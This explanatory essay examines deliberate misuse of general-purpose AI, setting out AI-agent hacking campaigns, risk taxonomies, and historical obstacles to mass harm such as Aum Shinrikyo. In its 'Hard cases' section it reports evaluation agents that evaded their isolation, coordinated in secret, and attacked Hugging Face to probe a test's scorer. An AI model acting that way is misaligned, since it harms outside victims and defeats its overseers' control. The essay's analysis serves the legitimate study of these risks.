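# Misuse of powerful AI, and why one system with many skills differs from earlier technologies

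## What misuse of AI means and the argument in outline

Misuse of artificial intelligence is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person or organisation to cause harm. The main examples are fraud, break-ins to computer networks, propaganda, surveillance and work towards biological or chemical weapons, all of which predate AI. A common argument is that general-purpose AI still changes the problem, because one system can supply skills that a large harmful project once needed many experts to provide, combine those skills into a working operation, and run as many cheap copies at once.

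Breaking into companies for money is one crime we can compare before and after powerful AI. Conti was a ransomware gang (ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays) that ran much like a mid-sized firm. Working from leaked chat logs, the security blog Krebs on Security (2022) lists separate departments for programmers, testers who checked malicious code against security products, administrators who ran the servers, reverse engineers who took software apart to find weaknesses, and intruders who broke into corporate networks. A human resources department interviewed recruits. The threat-intelligence firm KELA (2022) adds negotiators and specialists in research from public sources. At the end of July 2021, the gang had 87 people on salary, most of them earning $1,000 to $2,000 a month.

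In the autumn of 2026, a single hacker used AI agents instead of staff to attack corporate websites. A Reuters story, which NDTV ran as *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, reports that the hacker gave instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters, and that the agents tried more than 1,200 sites and broke into more than 100 companies. The attacks cost roughly $5,000, or about $50 per successful break-in. Conti also encrypted files, negotiated ransoms and kept a network of infected machines running around the clock. As far as anyone has established, the lone hacker only broke in, and Reuters could not determine how much data left the victims' systems. So the agents did the parts of Conti's work that involved finding weaknesses and breaking in, and probably some of the programming.

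### The terms

In misuse, the harmful aim comes from a person. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the system may do exactly what its user asks, so nothing has to malfunction. Misuse therefore differs from accidents, in which error, failure or carelessness causes harm that nobody intended; from misalignment, in which a system pursues something that neither its developer nor its user wanted; and from structural risk, in which changed incentives and institutions cause harm without any single wrongdoer or faulty system. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls misuse "malicious use".

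A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many kinds of task, such as coding, biology and persuasion, without being built separately for each one. An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop. It takes an action, receives the result and chooses the next action. Scaffolding is the software around the model that gives it those tools, a memory and a sequence of tasks. It can be as simple as a calculator app connected to a model that is bad at arithmetic.

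Nearly all the skills at issue are dual-use, meaning that they can be used for both good and harm. Someone who tests a bank's defences with its consent does much the same work as someone who plans to rob it, so a developer who removes the skill from a model makes it unavailable to the tester as well as the robber.

Uplift is how much more an actor achieves with AI than with the other means available. The comparison matters more than the raw result. A model that repeats what a search engine would have turned up in a minute gives no uplift, however alarming the text looks. An uplift study therefore compares people who have the model with people who have, say, only the internet. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* writes an assisted user's capability as

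$$C_{\text{user,eff}} = f(C_{\text{user}}, C_{\text{AI}}, X)$$

where the first term in the brackets is what the user can do alone, the second is what the AI can do, and X is the outside access that the two have between them. The formula has no numbers behind it, and it leaves room for assistance to make things worse. Its value is as a reminder that uplift depends on a pairing of user, model and circumstances, so no model has a single figure for it.

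Integration means covering several skills that a project needs and joining them into one working operation. An attacker can cover many skills without joining them. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had banned for malicious cyber activity. The median account used Claude for 16 distinct attack techniques. Five years earlier, that breadth might have suggested a well-funded team. Yet breadth correlated only weakly (r = 0.27) with the risk score that Anthropic gave each account. The group with the maximum score used 30 techniques, but dozens of accounts with middling scores each used about as many. The group stood out because its scaffolding, the software around the model, let the model move from one stage of an attack to the next largely on its own. The score measures how worrying a case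 looks to Anthropic rather than how much damage it caused.

Scale is how many operations an actor can run, how fast, at what cost and against how many targets. Computers increased scale long before general-purpose AI. *The Coming AI Hackers* (Schneier, 2021) gives the example of stock trading, an old activity that became a different one once computers did it at superhuman speed.

### The six premises

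The argument has five premises and a conclusion, which people usually count as a sixth. Each appears here with the findings that would refute it.

1. *Deliberate misuse of technology is old.* Hardly anything could overturn this. The trouble starts when people read a trend into it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) offers a sequence in which one person with a rock could harm perhaps 5 people, one with a bomb 100, and one with a nuclear weapon in 1945 some 250,000. But no one person could have built that weapon. It took a state and a very large workforce, and that dependence is the subject of the next premise.

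2. *Large harms needed many skills, usually spread over many people, and this held them back.* The premise is false if something else did the holding back, such as scarce materials, lack of money, fear of arrest, or a shortage of people who wanted the harm. It is also false if teams were easy to assemble and run. Conti is a mixed case. The gang struggled to keep enough programmers, and it repeatedly lost infected machines through simple oversights such as an unpaid bill. It also brought down nearly all the networks of Ireland's health service in May 2021, at an estimated cost of more than $600 million.

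3. *One general-purpose model now holds many of those skills.* High average marks cannot establish this, since a project can die on the one skill that the model lacks. What would refute it is a pattern of gaps at steps that a project cannot do without, or proof that good test results do not carry over to messy work. Bengio and colleagues, reviewing evidence up to December 2025, call the abilities of leading systems "jagged" and warn that tests before release often seem to overstate practical usefulness.

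4. *Agents can join the skills into an operation.* Suppose a person still has to carry the results from stage to stage, and needs expertise to do it. Then AI has supplied some assistants, and the hard part of running a team remains. The campaign in Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks* looked partly like this: the twelve agents had separate roles and did not interact, and the operator sat in the middle lining up their work.

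5. *Copies are cheap and widely available.* A company can run many instances of a closed model on its own machines and sell access, or it can publish the parameters, which makes the model open-weight: anyone can run it and alter it. For closed models the premise fails if providers reliably keep harmful users out. For open-weight models it fails if they lag too far behind to be of much use. High running costs would defeat it in both cases.

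6. *So more actors can do more harm than before.* This does not follow from the rest without help. Defenders can buy the same models, and a person with every skill may still lack the materials or the patience. If defence gains as much as attack does, or if the remaining obstacles bind as tightly as the old ones did, all five premises could be true and the conclusion false. Bengio and colleagues leave both matters open. They call it uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI in cyberspace, and they find it hard to judge how far material barriers still restrain people who seek biological or chemical weapons.

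Some security firms accept much of this but doubt that anything basic has changed. Sophos (2026) reports a case in which agents cut weeks of manual work on malicious code to days, but holds that the fundamentals of intrusion have changed much less than its speed. It notes that attackers still need a way in, still move through the network, and still take data out through channels that defenders can watch. Santiago Pontiroli of the security company Acronis regards AI as an accelerator rather than a wholly new class of risk, according to IT Brief Australia. His own research unit uncovered the twelve-agent campaign and concluded from it that one person can now do what used to take a full team.

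The view that AI misuse is different in kind and the view that AI only accelerates existing misuse are more compatible than they seem. The conclusion requires only more actors and more harm, and acceleration can produce both. Schneier wrote in 2021 that AI hacking would differ from what came before in kind as well as degree. At the time, he thought practical uses of general AI were probably decades away. Whether the difference is called one of kind or degree matters much less than whether defenders speed up at the same rate as attackers.

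### How strong the leading systems are

By November 2026, few people disputed that the best models had a broad range of skills. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) gives equal weight in its index to office-style knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The top score was 58 in late October. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 65 in November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested new models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including cybersecurity, biology, law and chip design. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but they judged it bad at software engineering.

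The commentator Zvi also writes, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, that the same model solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted, so it works best for people who know how to set up a task. In a harmful project, that weakness would presumably hinder a beginner more than an expert. All of these tests measure legitimate work, so a high score in biology does not show that a model could carry out a weapons project.

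Powerful AI is also cheap to use. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists both Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). Some versions are less widely available. Anthropic sells Mythos 5.2, a version of Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, mainly to organisations that pass a verification programme, and OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers.

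Open-weight models, which are not subject to such controls, trail the leading models. When Artificial Analysis moved to a new set of tests in October, the gap between the best open-weight model and the overall leader grew from 3 points to 12. Part of that increase may come from the change of tests. But the developer of the top open-weight model had not yet released its weights, so the gap between the leader and the best model people could download was at least 12 points.

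The operator of the twelve agents ran into both limits. Commercial models repeatedly refused to find or exploit vulnerabilities, so the operator ran weaker models locally, and these made many mistakes. The hacker of autumn 2026 had more success, apparently using a mixture of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Almost anyone can therefore cheaply get either a somewhat weaker model or a strong one whose safeguards sometimes fail.

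### Weak actors and capable actors

"More actors can do more harm" contains two claims that people often treat as one. The first is that someone who could not have carried out a harmful project at all now can. The second is that actors who were already capable, such as a competent gang or a state agency, do more of what they already did, or do it faster and to more victims. Evidence for one claim may have no bearing on the other. If beginners fail in a laboratory trial, AI may still help experts, and an intelligence service's successful espionage campaign does not show that a beginner could have run it.

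Simple arithmetic helps to distinguish AI's effect on weak actors from its effect on skilled ones. Expected harm is roughly the number of actors, times the attempts each makes, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm from a success. Making weak actors more capable increases expected harm mainly by raising the number of actors and their chance of success. For actors who are already skilled, the chance of success has less room to rise. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts estimated how much AI would help competent attackers get into a target. The baseline chance of success was already 60%, which the experts consistently named as a main constraint on improvement. Even perfect assistance could multiply 60% by no more than about 1.7, whereas a beginner who starts at 2% (a figure chosen only for illustration) could in principle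 improve fiftyfold.

But that ceiling applies to each attempt, and capable actors can still gain on the other terms. If AI agents let a gang attack ten companies in the time one used to take, the gang gets ten times as many successes at the same success rate.

Beginners have made real gains too, though uneven ones. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a novice who breached 14 companies but left serious gaps in his own work. The agents gave him technique but evidently not the caution of an experienced criminal. Guru and colleagues found a similar pattern among the banned accounts they studied. In the second half of their study year, more low- and mid-skill actors used Claude for live operations inside a victim's network, whereas earlier they had mostly used it to prepare. The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher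 rose from about 33% to 56%, though better detection may explain some of the rise.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's main worry about biological weapons is that AI will give people who want to commit mass killings the skill they have so far lacked, though he also mentions the danger of making experts more capable. Cybercrime already has many competent attackers, and each success funds the next attempt, so AI could well do more damage there by helping them than by helping novices.

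## How misuse differs from accidents, misalignment and structural risk

The six premises concern people who set out to do harm. AI can also cause harm that nobody intended, and researchers classify the possible harms in several ways. Most treat misuse as a separate category, but they disagree about what the other categories should be and, less obviously, about what "misuse" covers.

### Five ways to divide the risks

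In 2019, discussions of AI risk usually divided it into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. They added a structural perspective. Under their test, misuse or accident describes a danger well if changing one person's behaviour, such as a criminal's or a careless engineer's, would reduce it a lot. If the danger would stay roughly the same, its source is the situation people are in.

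Their main example is nuclear deterrence, which relies on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made missile submarines much easier to track, a state that feared losing its own might escalate early in a crisis, even if it wanted only to defend itself. Nobody would have misused AI, no system would have malfunctioned, and the fighting might not involve AI at all.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists four sources of catastrophe, each with its own immediate cause: malicious use (someone's intention), AI races (the competitive environment), organisational risks (an accident) and rogue AIs (something internal to the AI). This gives misalignment its own category, where in the older split it had to count as a kind of accident.

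*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) classifies risks by which actor, if any, has bad intent. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. In misuse the user is the adversary, and in misalignment the AI is. Mistakes and structural risks have no adversary.

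Shah and colleagues distinguish misalignment from a mistake by whether the system "knowingly" causes harm, but they use the word broadly. A system counts as knowingly causing harm if the reason for the harm lies in the model or its training, where someone could in principle detect it, even if the model could never put it into words. A system that jokes about death to a user at a funeral is making a mistake if nobody has told it about the funeral.

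Bengio and colleagues divide AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both ordinary unreliability and loss of control, so a chatbot's factual error is in the same category as a system that escapes its operators' control. Systemic risks cover effects on the labour market and on human autonomy.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) singles out four risks for developers of the most capable models to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The list sets out what developers should test for, and it is mostly organised by danger rather than cause, so a dangerous pathogen belongs under the same heading whether a terrorist or a careless laboratory released it.

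| Division | Groups | What decides the group |
|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse, accidents, structure | Whether changing one person's behaviour would remove much of the risk |
| Hendrycks and co-authors | Malicious use, AI races, organisational risks, rogue AIs | The immediate cause |
| Shah and colleagues | Misuse, misalignment, mistakes, structural risks | Who, if anyone, has bad intent |
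| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use, malfunctions, systemic risks | Whether the harm comes from a user's aim, a failing system or effects across society |
| EU code of practice | Weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation | Mostly the kind of danger |

Every scheme that divides AI risks by cause includes misuse, but misalignment counts as an accident in one, a malfunction in another and a separate group in the rest. Definitions of misuse also differ. Zwetsloot and Dafoe define it as unethical use, whereas Shah and colleagues require the user to act against the developer's intent. Most cases of fraud or hacking satisfy both definitions, but some state uses do not.

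### Obedience does not remove the danger

The main reason to treat misuse separately is that a system free of errors and wrong goals will still help a user who wants to hurt someone.

The philosopher Simon Friederich argued in 2023 that aligned AGI, meaning AGI that tries to do what the people in charge of it want, would help those people dominate others if they wanted to. According to *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025), he took this to follow from the definition, since a completely aligned system does whatever its operators want. A badly misaligned system would make a poor weapon by comparison, because carrying out a plan with many steps requires a tool that reliably follows the plan.

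Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung share the worry but reject the argument from the definition. They point out that a system is always aligned with some person or group, *A*, and that the argument depends on who *A* is. If *A* is one user or one company, the system gives no weight to anyone else's interests, and members of *A* can turn it against the rest of the world. If *A* includes every being whose interests matter morally, there is no one outside it to wrong, and the argument fails. Such a system would have to refuse some of its users' requests, so being aligned would no longer mean being obedient.

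They also distinguish static alignment, in which a system's goals match people's goals now, from dynamic alignment, in which the system adjusts as people change their minds. Dynamic alignment is more useful to a wrongdoer because long plans need correcting along the way. Static alignment limits that kind of misuse, but the system may become misaligned as soon as its operators want something new.

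Whether alignment work makes misuse more likely in practice depends on the method. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer, usually aiming for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Helpfulness and honesty make the model more likely to give a malicious user accurate assistance. Harmlessness makes this less likely, but users have repeatedly found ways around it, and a small amount of further training can undo it. Anthropic researchers acknowledged in 2022 that their related method, which uses feedback from a model instead of people, also makes it easier to train "pernicious systems".

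From this, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that some influential alignment techniques probably do raise the chance of catastrophic misuse, to the extent that they work. They call the matter speculative and considered only a few techniques. But a model without any such training would be of little use to criminals or paying customers, and no company is going to sell it, so the practical choice is between a model trained to do nearly anything its user asks and one trained to refuse some things. The operator of the twelve-agent hacking campaign found that refusals have some effect.

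A sufficiently capable agent with a firm goal of resisting misuse might be very hard to misuse. But few customers want an assistant that resists them, and one strand of safety research aims instead for corrigible systems, which let people correct or replace their goals. Corrigibility is a sensible precaution against misalignment, because developers will probably get some goals wrong, but it also lets whoever gains control of the system redirect it. I think this conflict is a better reason to keep misuse and misalignment separate than the argument from the definition, because a developer who treats both as "unsafe AI" could reduce one risk while unknowingly increasing the other.

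The remedies differ as well. Against misuse, Shah and colleagues propose keeping dangerous capabilities away from people who would abuse them, by vetting users, watching for suspicious requests and protecting the model's parameters from theft. Against misalignment, they propose better oversight during training, and then treating the model like an employee whom a company does not fully trust. The threat of prison can also deter people from misuse, but it has no obvious equivalent for a model.

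Monitoring and access controls are used against both misuse and misalignment, but they restrict the user in the first case and the model in the second. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add social measures that should reduce both risks, including outside risk assessments, clearer liability and less racing between developers. Publishing a model's parameters is harder to judge because it helps independent safety researchers and keeps power from concentrating in a few companies, but also lets anyone remove the safeguards.

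### Objections to a sharp line

The same capabilities can contribute to every category of risk. A model that can break into a company's network could do so for a criminal (misuse), in pursuit of a goal that nobody gave it (misalignment), or because someone typed the wrong address (an accident). A developer who measures hacking skill therefore learns something about all three. This is a good reason to share tests between categories but a weaker reason to merge them, because the developer can't tell from the result whether to vet customers or retrain the model.

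Another objection is that dividing risks into accidents and misuse obscures who is to blame. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, argues that most existential risk from AI ("x-risk", the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad) resembles climate change, in that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world but many people will accept some risk of it in return for a large personal benefit. "Misuse" suggests that someone intended harm and "accident" that nobody could have foreseen it, so neither word fits a company that cuts corners under competitive pressure when it ought to know better.

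Several readers disputed what "accident" implies. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that people are often blamed for accidents. The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, for example, assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah, later the first author of the Google DeepMind paper, thought "structural" was more likely to let people off, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation did wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that talk of accidents would lead people to think developers need only be more careful, when the incentives push them towards carelessness.

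This dispute is mostly about accidents and leaves the category of misuse fairly intact. When another reader suggested that "misuse" still fits cases in which operators use an obedient AI for bad ends, Krueger somewhat agreed. But his point about incentives also applies to misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that AI companies earn more by making models useful to their users, even where this weakens protection against misuse. If a fraudster then exploits a model that its developer rushed to release, the fraudster is guilty, but the rush also contributed. An investigation that looks only at the fraudster will miss the rushed release, which is the part a regulator could most easily change.

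Byrnes described a case that fits neither label. Two countries at war each ask their AI to help them win, and the two systems together kill everyone. Both systems do roughly what their users want, and neither government has to be a "bad actor" in the usual sense. The example is a better reason to add a structural category, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe did, than to drop the misuse category.

Another commenter compared AI with guns. Better safety rules can stop an actor from firing a real gun in place of a prop, legislation and security can make school shootings less likely, and preventing wars takes diplomacy. All three have complicated causes, but someone who wants to prevent them still needs to tell them apart. Krueger allowed that the distinction might help in "some very limited contexts", but choosing a remedy is an important use for it.

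### When harms interact

A different challenge comes from Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*. A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. Bales's argument has three steps: AI will cause several distinct harms, these will interact so that the whole is much worse than the sum of the parts, and the result could be an existential catastrophe. If harm can be put on a numerical scale, the second step amounts to

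$$H(f_1, f_2, \dots, f_n) \gg \sum_{i=1}^{n} H(f_i)$$

where each *f* is one source of harm, such as cyberattacks or unemployment, and *H* is the damage from the sources in brackets.

Some interactions involve only two harms. For instance, a cyberattack might expose knowledge that helps someone build a weapon. Bales puts more weight on a general mechanism: one harm weakens society's ability to deal with the others. Job losses and inequality could cause unrest and make governments less effective. Repeated attacks could use up money and staff, much as Covid left British hospitals with little spare capacity at its peaks. Rich people could pay to avoid the worst effects and lose interest in fixing them, and disinformation could make it harder for everyone else to agree on what was wrong.

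On Bales's account, the damage from a successful attack depends on what else is happening, whereas the simple calculation of expected harm treats it as a fixed number. The same attack on a hospital, for example, does more damage when the neighbouring hospitals are already full.

No one knows how large the effect would be. Bales claims only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to investigate, and deliberately concentrates on scenarios in which AI's harms outweigh its benefits. Interactions between risks can also reduce harm, as when a frightening accident leads to rules that might prevent misuse too. The argument still relies on separate categories, because harms have to be distinguishable before anyone can say that they interact. But it does undermine the practice of estimating each risk alone and adding up the results.

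### Hard cases

On 11–13 July 2026, intruders attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. From the outside, the attack looks like misuse. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The agents were taking a test of their hacking abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 joined the attack.

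This was not misuse, because no person had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. It was partly an accident, since the isolation failed, but misalignment describes the agents' conduct better. METR judged that they mainly wanted to understand how the test's scorer worked, and OpenAI had not asked them to break into another company to find out. Shah and colleagues' broad sense of "knowingly" would probably cover this, because the attack seems to have come from the agents themselves and their training.

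At first, the classification made little difference to the victim, Hugging Face, which had to get the intruders out whoever had sent them. The classification matters more for what we can infer from the incident. The attack is evidence that agents can carry out a real attack together, which is relevant to what a criminal could do with similar agents. It is not evidence of how many criminals would try.

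Whether harm caused by a careless user counts as an accident or as misuse can depend on whether the user knows about it. A shop owner might tell an agent to find out what competitors charge, give it broad permissions and never check on it. If the agent breaks into a competitor's database, the harm counts as an accident on the user's side because the owner did not want a break-in, even if the agent's behaviour was also misaligned. But if the owner reads the log, sees what the agent is doing and lets it carry on, it is reasonable to speak of misuse from that point, since, as Krueger put it in the discussion of his post, "A known side-effect is not an accident."

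Some cases fall between those two versions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Early commentators blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt under pressure to impress a new chief executive. They took a risk deliberately but didn't want anyone to get hurt. That makes the crash an accident with a structural cause, though it does not make the engineers blameless. Criminal law often separates purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence to capture such differences, which a simple division between misuse and accident would miss.

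In some research, only the researcher knows the purpose. Someone developing a vaccine and someone planning an attack may ask for help with a dangerous virus in identical words. Whether the request is misuse depends on that purpose, which the AI developer cannot see.

Monitoring is of limited help because malicious users are rare, so even an accurate monitor flags mostly legitimate requests. Suppose that one in 10,000 requests on a sensitive topic comes from someone who means harm, and that a monitor flags 99% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others. These figures are illustrative and optimistic. Out of a million requests, the monitor flags 99 malicious ones and about 10,000 legitimate ones, so roughly one flag in a hundred is right. Refusing every flagged request would block a lot of legitimate work. A developer can instead check who the user is, or restrict the most dangerous help to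 approved institutions. Neither approach establishes the user's intent, so the category of misuse is more useful for explaining the danger than for sorting individual requests.

Governments are the hardest case because they can make their own conduct legal. Bales counts it as misuse when a state uses AI surveillance to enforce repressive laws or identify protesters. Shah and colleagues define misuse as acting against the developer's intent, so this surveillance might not count if the developer built the system for the secret police. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung close this gap by counting developers as possible misusers, along with governments that coerce them.

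If misuse means deliberate use to cause harm, a use can be misuse even if the law permits it and the developer agrees to it. But someone has to decide what counts as harm. Police can use the same face-recognition system to find a kidnapped child and to find a demonstrator, and an official may sincerely believe that both uses protect the public. Plainly repressive use is misuse, but arrest, one of the usual remedies, cannot be expected when the police are responsible. The remaining remedy is pressure from courts, voters, other states and the companies that supply the technology, which is much closer to the remedy for a structural risk.

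## What limited deliberate harm before AI

The second premise claims that the need for many skills held back large harms. There are few historical cases to test this against, and in the best-documented one, a lack of skill was only one of several obstacles.

### Scarce materials and available knowledge

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, the computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) wrote that anyone who wanted a nuclear weapon in the twentieth century needed raw materials that were almost impossible to get and information that governments guarded closely. Biological and chemical weapons programmes also tended to be large. Joy expected genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics to be different, because individuals and small groups could use them without big facilities or rare materials. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He was even more worried because these technologies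 could copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered organism could keep multiplying after its release.

Joy's example of a dangerous individual was Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people over 17 years. "We're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist," Joy wrote. Kaczynski already had the motive and the patience, so Joy was assuming that training in molecular biology would have let him kill far more people.

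Some of Joy's contrast has held up well. Nobody can make a nuclear bomb without enriched uranium or plutonium, however expert they are, whereas ordinary suppliers sell most of what a biology laboratory uses. But Joy underestimated the harm possible in his own field, computing. He thought that uncontrolled copying on computer networks could be a nuisance, and at worst would disable a machine or take down a network. Taking down a network can do serious harm, as Conti did to Ireland's health service in 2021.

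There is little evidence that knowledge alone is enough to carry out a mass-casualty attack. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) cites predictions by several senior public figures and political scientists that terrorists would carry out such an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. According to *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, the only successful bioterrorist attack with a highly dangerous pathogen in that period was the mailing of anthrax letters to American politicians in 2001. Investigators concluded that the sender was a US bioweapons researcher who had stolen the sample from his own laboratory.

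That case partly supports Joy and is an exception to the view that large harms need a team, since one person was enough. But the researcher had learned his skills at an institution that also held the material, so his success is weak evidence of what an outsider could do with the same books.

### A cult with money and scientists

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that grew out of a yoga studio, seemed to have nearly everything such an outsider lacks. People who work on biological risk still bring it up when they discuss AI, as several did in *Artificial intelligence*, a 2026 Financial Times report in The Irish Times. Much of what we know about the cult's weapons work comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the study, and his team interviewed former leaders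 of the cult, some of them on death row.

By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Olson's *Aum Shinrikyo* (1999) puts worldwide membership at 20,000 to 40,000 and reports one leader's estimate that the cult was worth about $1.5 billion. It spent millions of dollars on its weapons programmes. The head of the biological work had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a doctor. The cult also had a motive, because its founder, Shoko Asahara, had come to believe that it should hasten the end of the world.

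The chemical programme eventually killed people, though it went badly for long stretches. The cult built a plant to produce thousands of kilograms of the nerve agent sarin a year, but an accident shut it in the summer of 1994. Its recruited scientists and engineers were mostly young and inexperienced, and the cult tried but failed to hire Russian chemical-weapons engineers to restart the plant.

In June 1994 members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, hoping to kill three judges hearing a case against the cult. Fox News reports that the wind shifted and the judges survived, but eight other people died. On 20 March 1995 the cult attacked five trains on the Tokyo subway.

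Sources give 12, 13 or 14 deaths for the Tokyo attack. Olson's figure of 12 was already too low when he published it, since The Japan Times (2020) reports that 13 victims had died by the end of 1996. A fourteenth, Sachiko Asakawa, died in March 2020 after 25 years with severe brain damage. ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing* gives the current figure of 14. Counts of the injured range from just under 3,800 to more than 6,200, partly because they measure different things. For example, the Public Security Intelligence Agency's *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks* gives a figure of more than 5,800, which covers people who received payments under a compensation law.

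The biological programme harmed no one, as far as anyone knows. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* counts ten failed attempts. The cult produced huge quantities of liquid meant to contain a deadly toxin, but it had no apparent ill effects on mice. One member nearly drowned after falling into a tank of it, but did not become ill.

Bleek thinks the cult most likely never obtained a harmful strain of either of the two bacteria it seriously worked with. But he calls the failure overdetermined, meaning it had more causes than it needed. Even with a harmful strain, the cult would probably have struggled to grow it. If it had succeeded, its members would almost certainly have exposed themselves to the bacteria. If they had avoided that, their crude equipment would still have made few people ill. An expert who could solve only one of these problems would not have made the attacks succeed.

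The cult's organisation added to its difficulties. According to the summary by Danzig's team, reprinted in Wittes's *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), the leaders did most of the key work themselves, which helped keep it secret but cut them off from people with the right skills. Asahara's authority made it easy to start and fund a programme, but it also gave control to people with poor judgement. His deputies often exaggerated their progress to please him, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). The head of the biological work was a virologist who knew little about growing bacteria.

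Police pressure also limited the cult, even though the police were very slow to act. In 1990 they arrested three leaders for fraud over a land purchase, without knowing that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. The cult's leaders took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled their chemical and biological facilities. The cult also avoided legitimate suppliers of bacteria for fear of being traced, which probably made obtaining the bacteria, the hardest step, more difficult.

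Bleek attributes Aum's failure with biological weapons about as much to bungling as to the inherent difficulty of the work, so a better-run group might get further. Danzig's team also warns against taking comfort from failures, because Aum's came before and alongside its successes. One very unusual cult cannot establish a general rule, but Aum had the money and the will, and lacked the right mixture of skills and an organisation that could use them. This is reasonable evidence that a lack of skills held back large harms, provided that secrecy and the police are also recognised as part of the explanation.

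### Skill that instructions do not carry

Danzig attributed the difference between the cult's two programmes to the kind of skill each needed. A suitably trained chemist can follow a recipe, he said at the launch of the study, but growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". Sociologists of science call this kind of practical skill tacit knowledge. People gain it by doing the work, usually alongside someone who already has it, and written instructions convey it poorly. A bread recipe lists quantities and times, but most people learn what properly kneaded dough feels like by kneading a lot of it.

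*Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos, 2014) describes how such skill shaped state weapons programmes. It draws on studies by Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of programmes in the United States, the Soviet Union and Iraq. Research, small-scale production, large-scale production, testing and weaponisation each needed different people in different teams. The teams also had to cooperate, because the work did not pass smoothly from one stage to the next.

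Some of the necessary skill therefore belongs to a group, not to any one member. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that success depends heavily on how a programme organises and manages its work, and that the same factors constrained smaller efforts in South Africa and in Aum. Secrecy adds to the difficulty, because people can't learn from colleagues they aren't allowed to talk to. If programmes with a state's money and protection found this hard, a hidden group will presumably find it harder.

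Tacit knowledge can also fade. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States funded programmes to stop Soviet weapons expertise from spreading, and Vogel's *Bioweapons proliferation* (2006) calls for ways to measure how much the skills of former Soviet weapons scientists erode over time. Technical papers do not decay in this way, which is one reason to doubt that having them is enough to have the capability.

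Some people expect technology to remove this barrier. Synthetic biology aims to make living things easier to engineer, and Marris and her co-authors quote an article that calls the field an "assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge". A background paper for the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, suggested that online communities were helping to pass on tacit knowledge and that kits let less skilled people do more. Marris and her co-authors consider such fears exaggerated and misplaced. According to a summary by George Mason University (2024), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that new tools, including AI, create their own problems, which take new expertise to solve.

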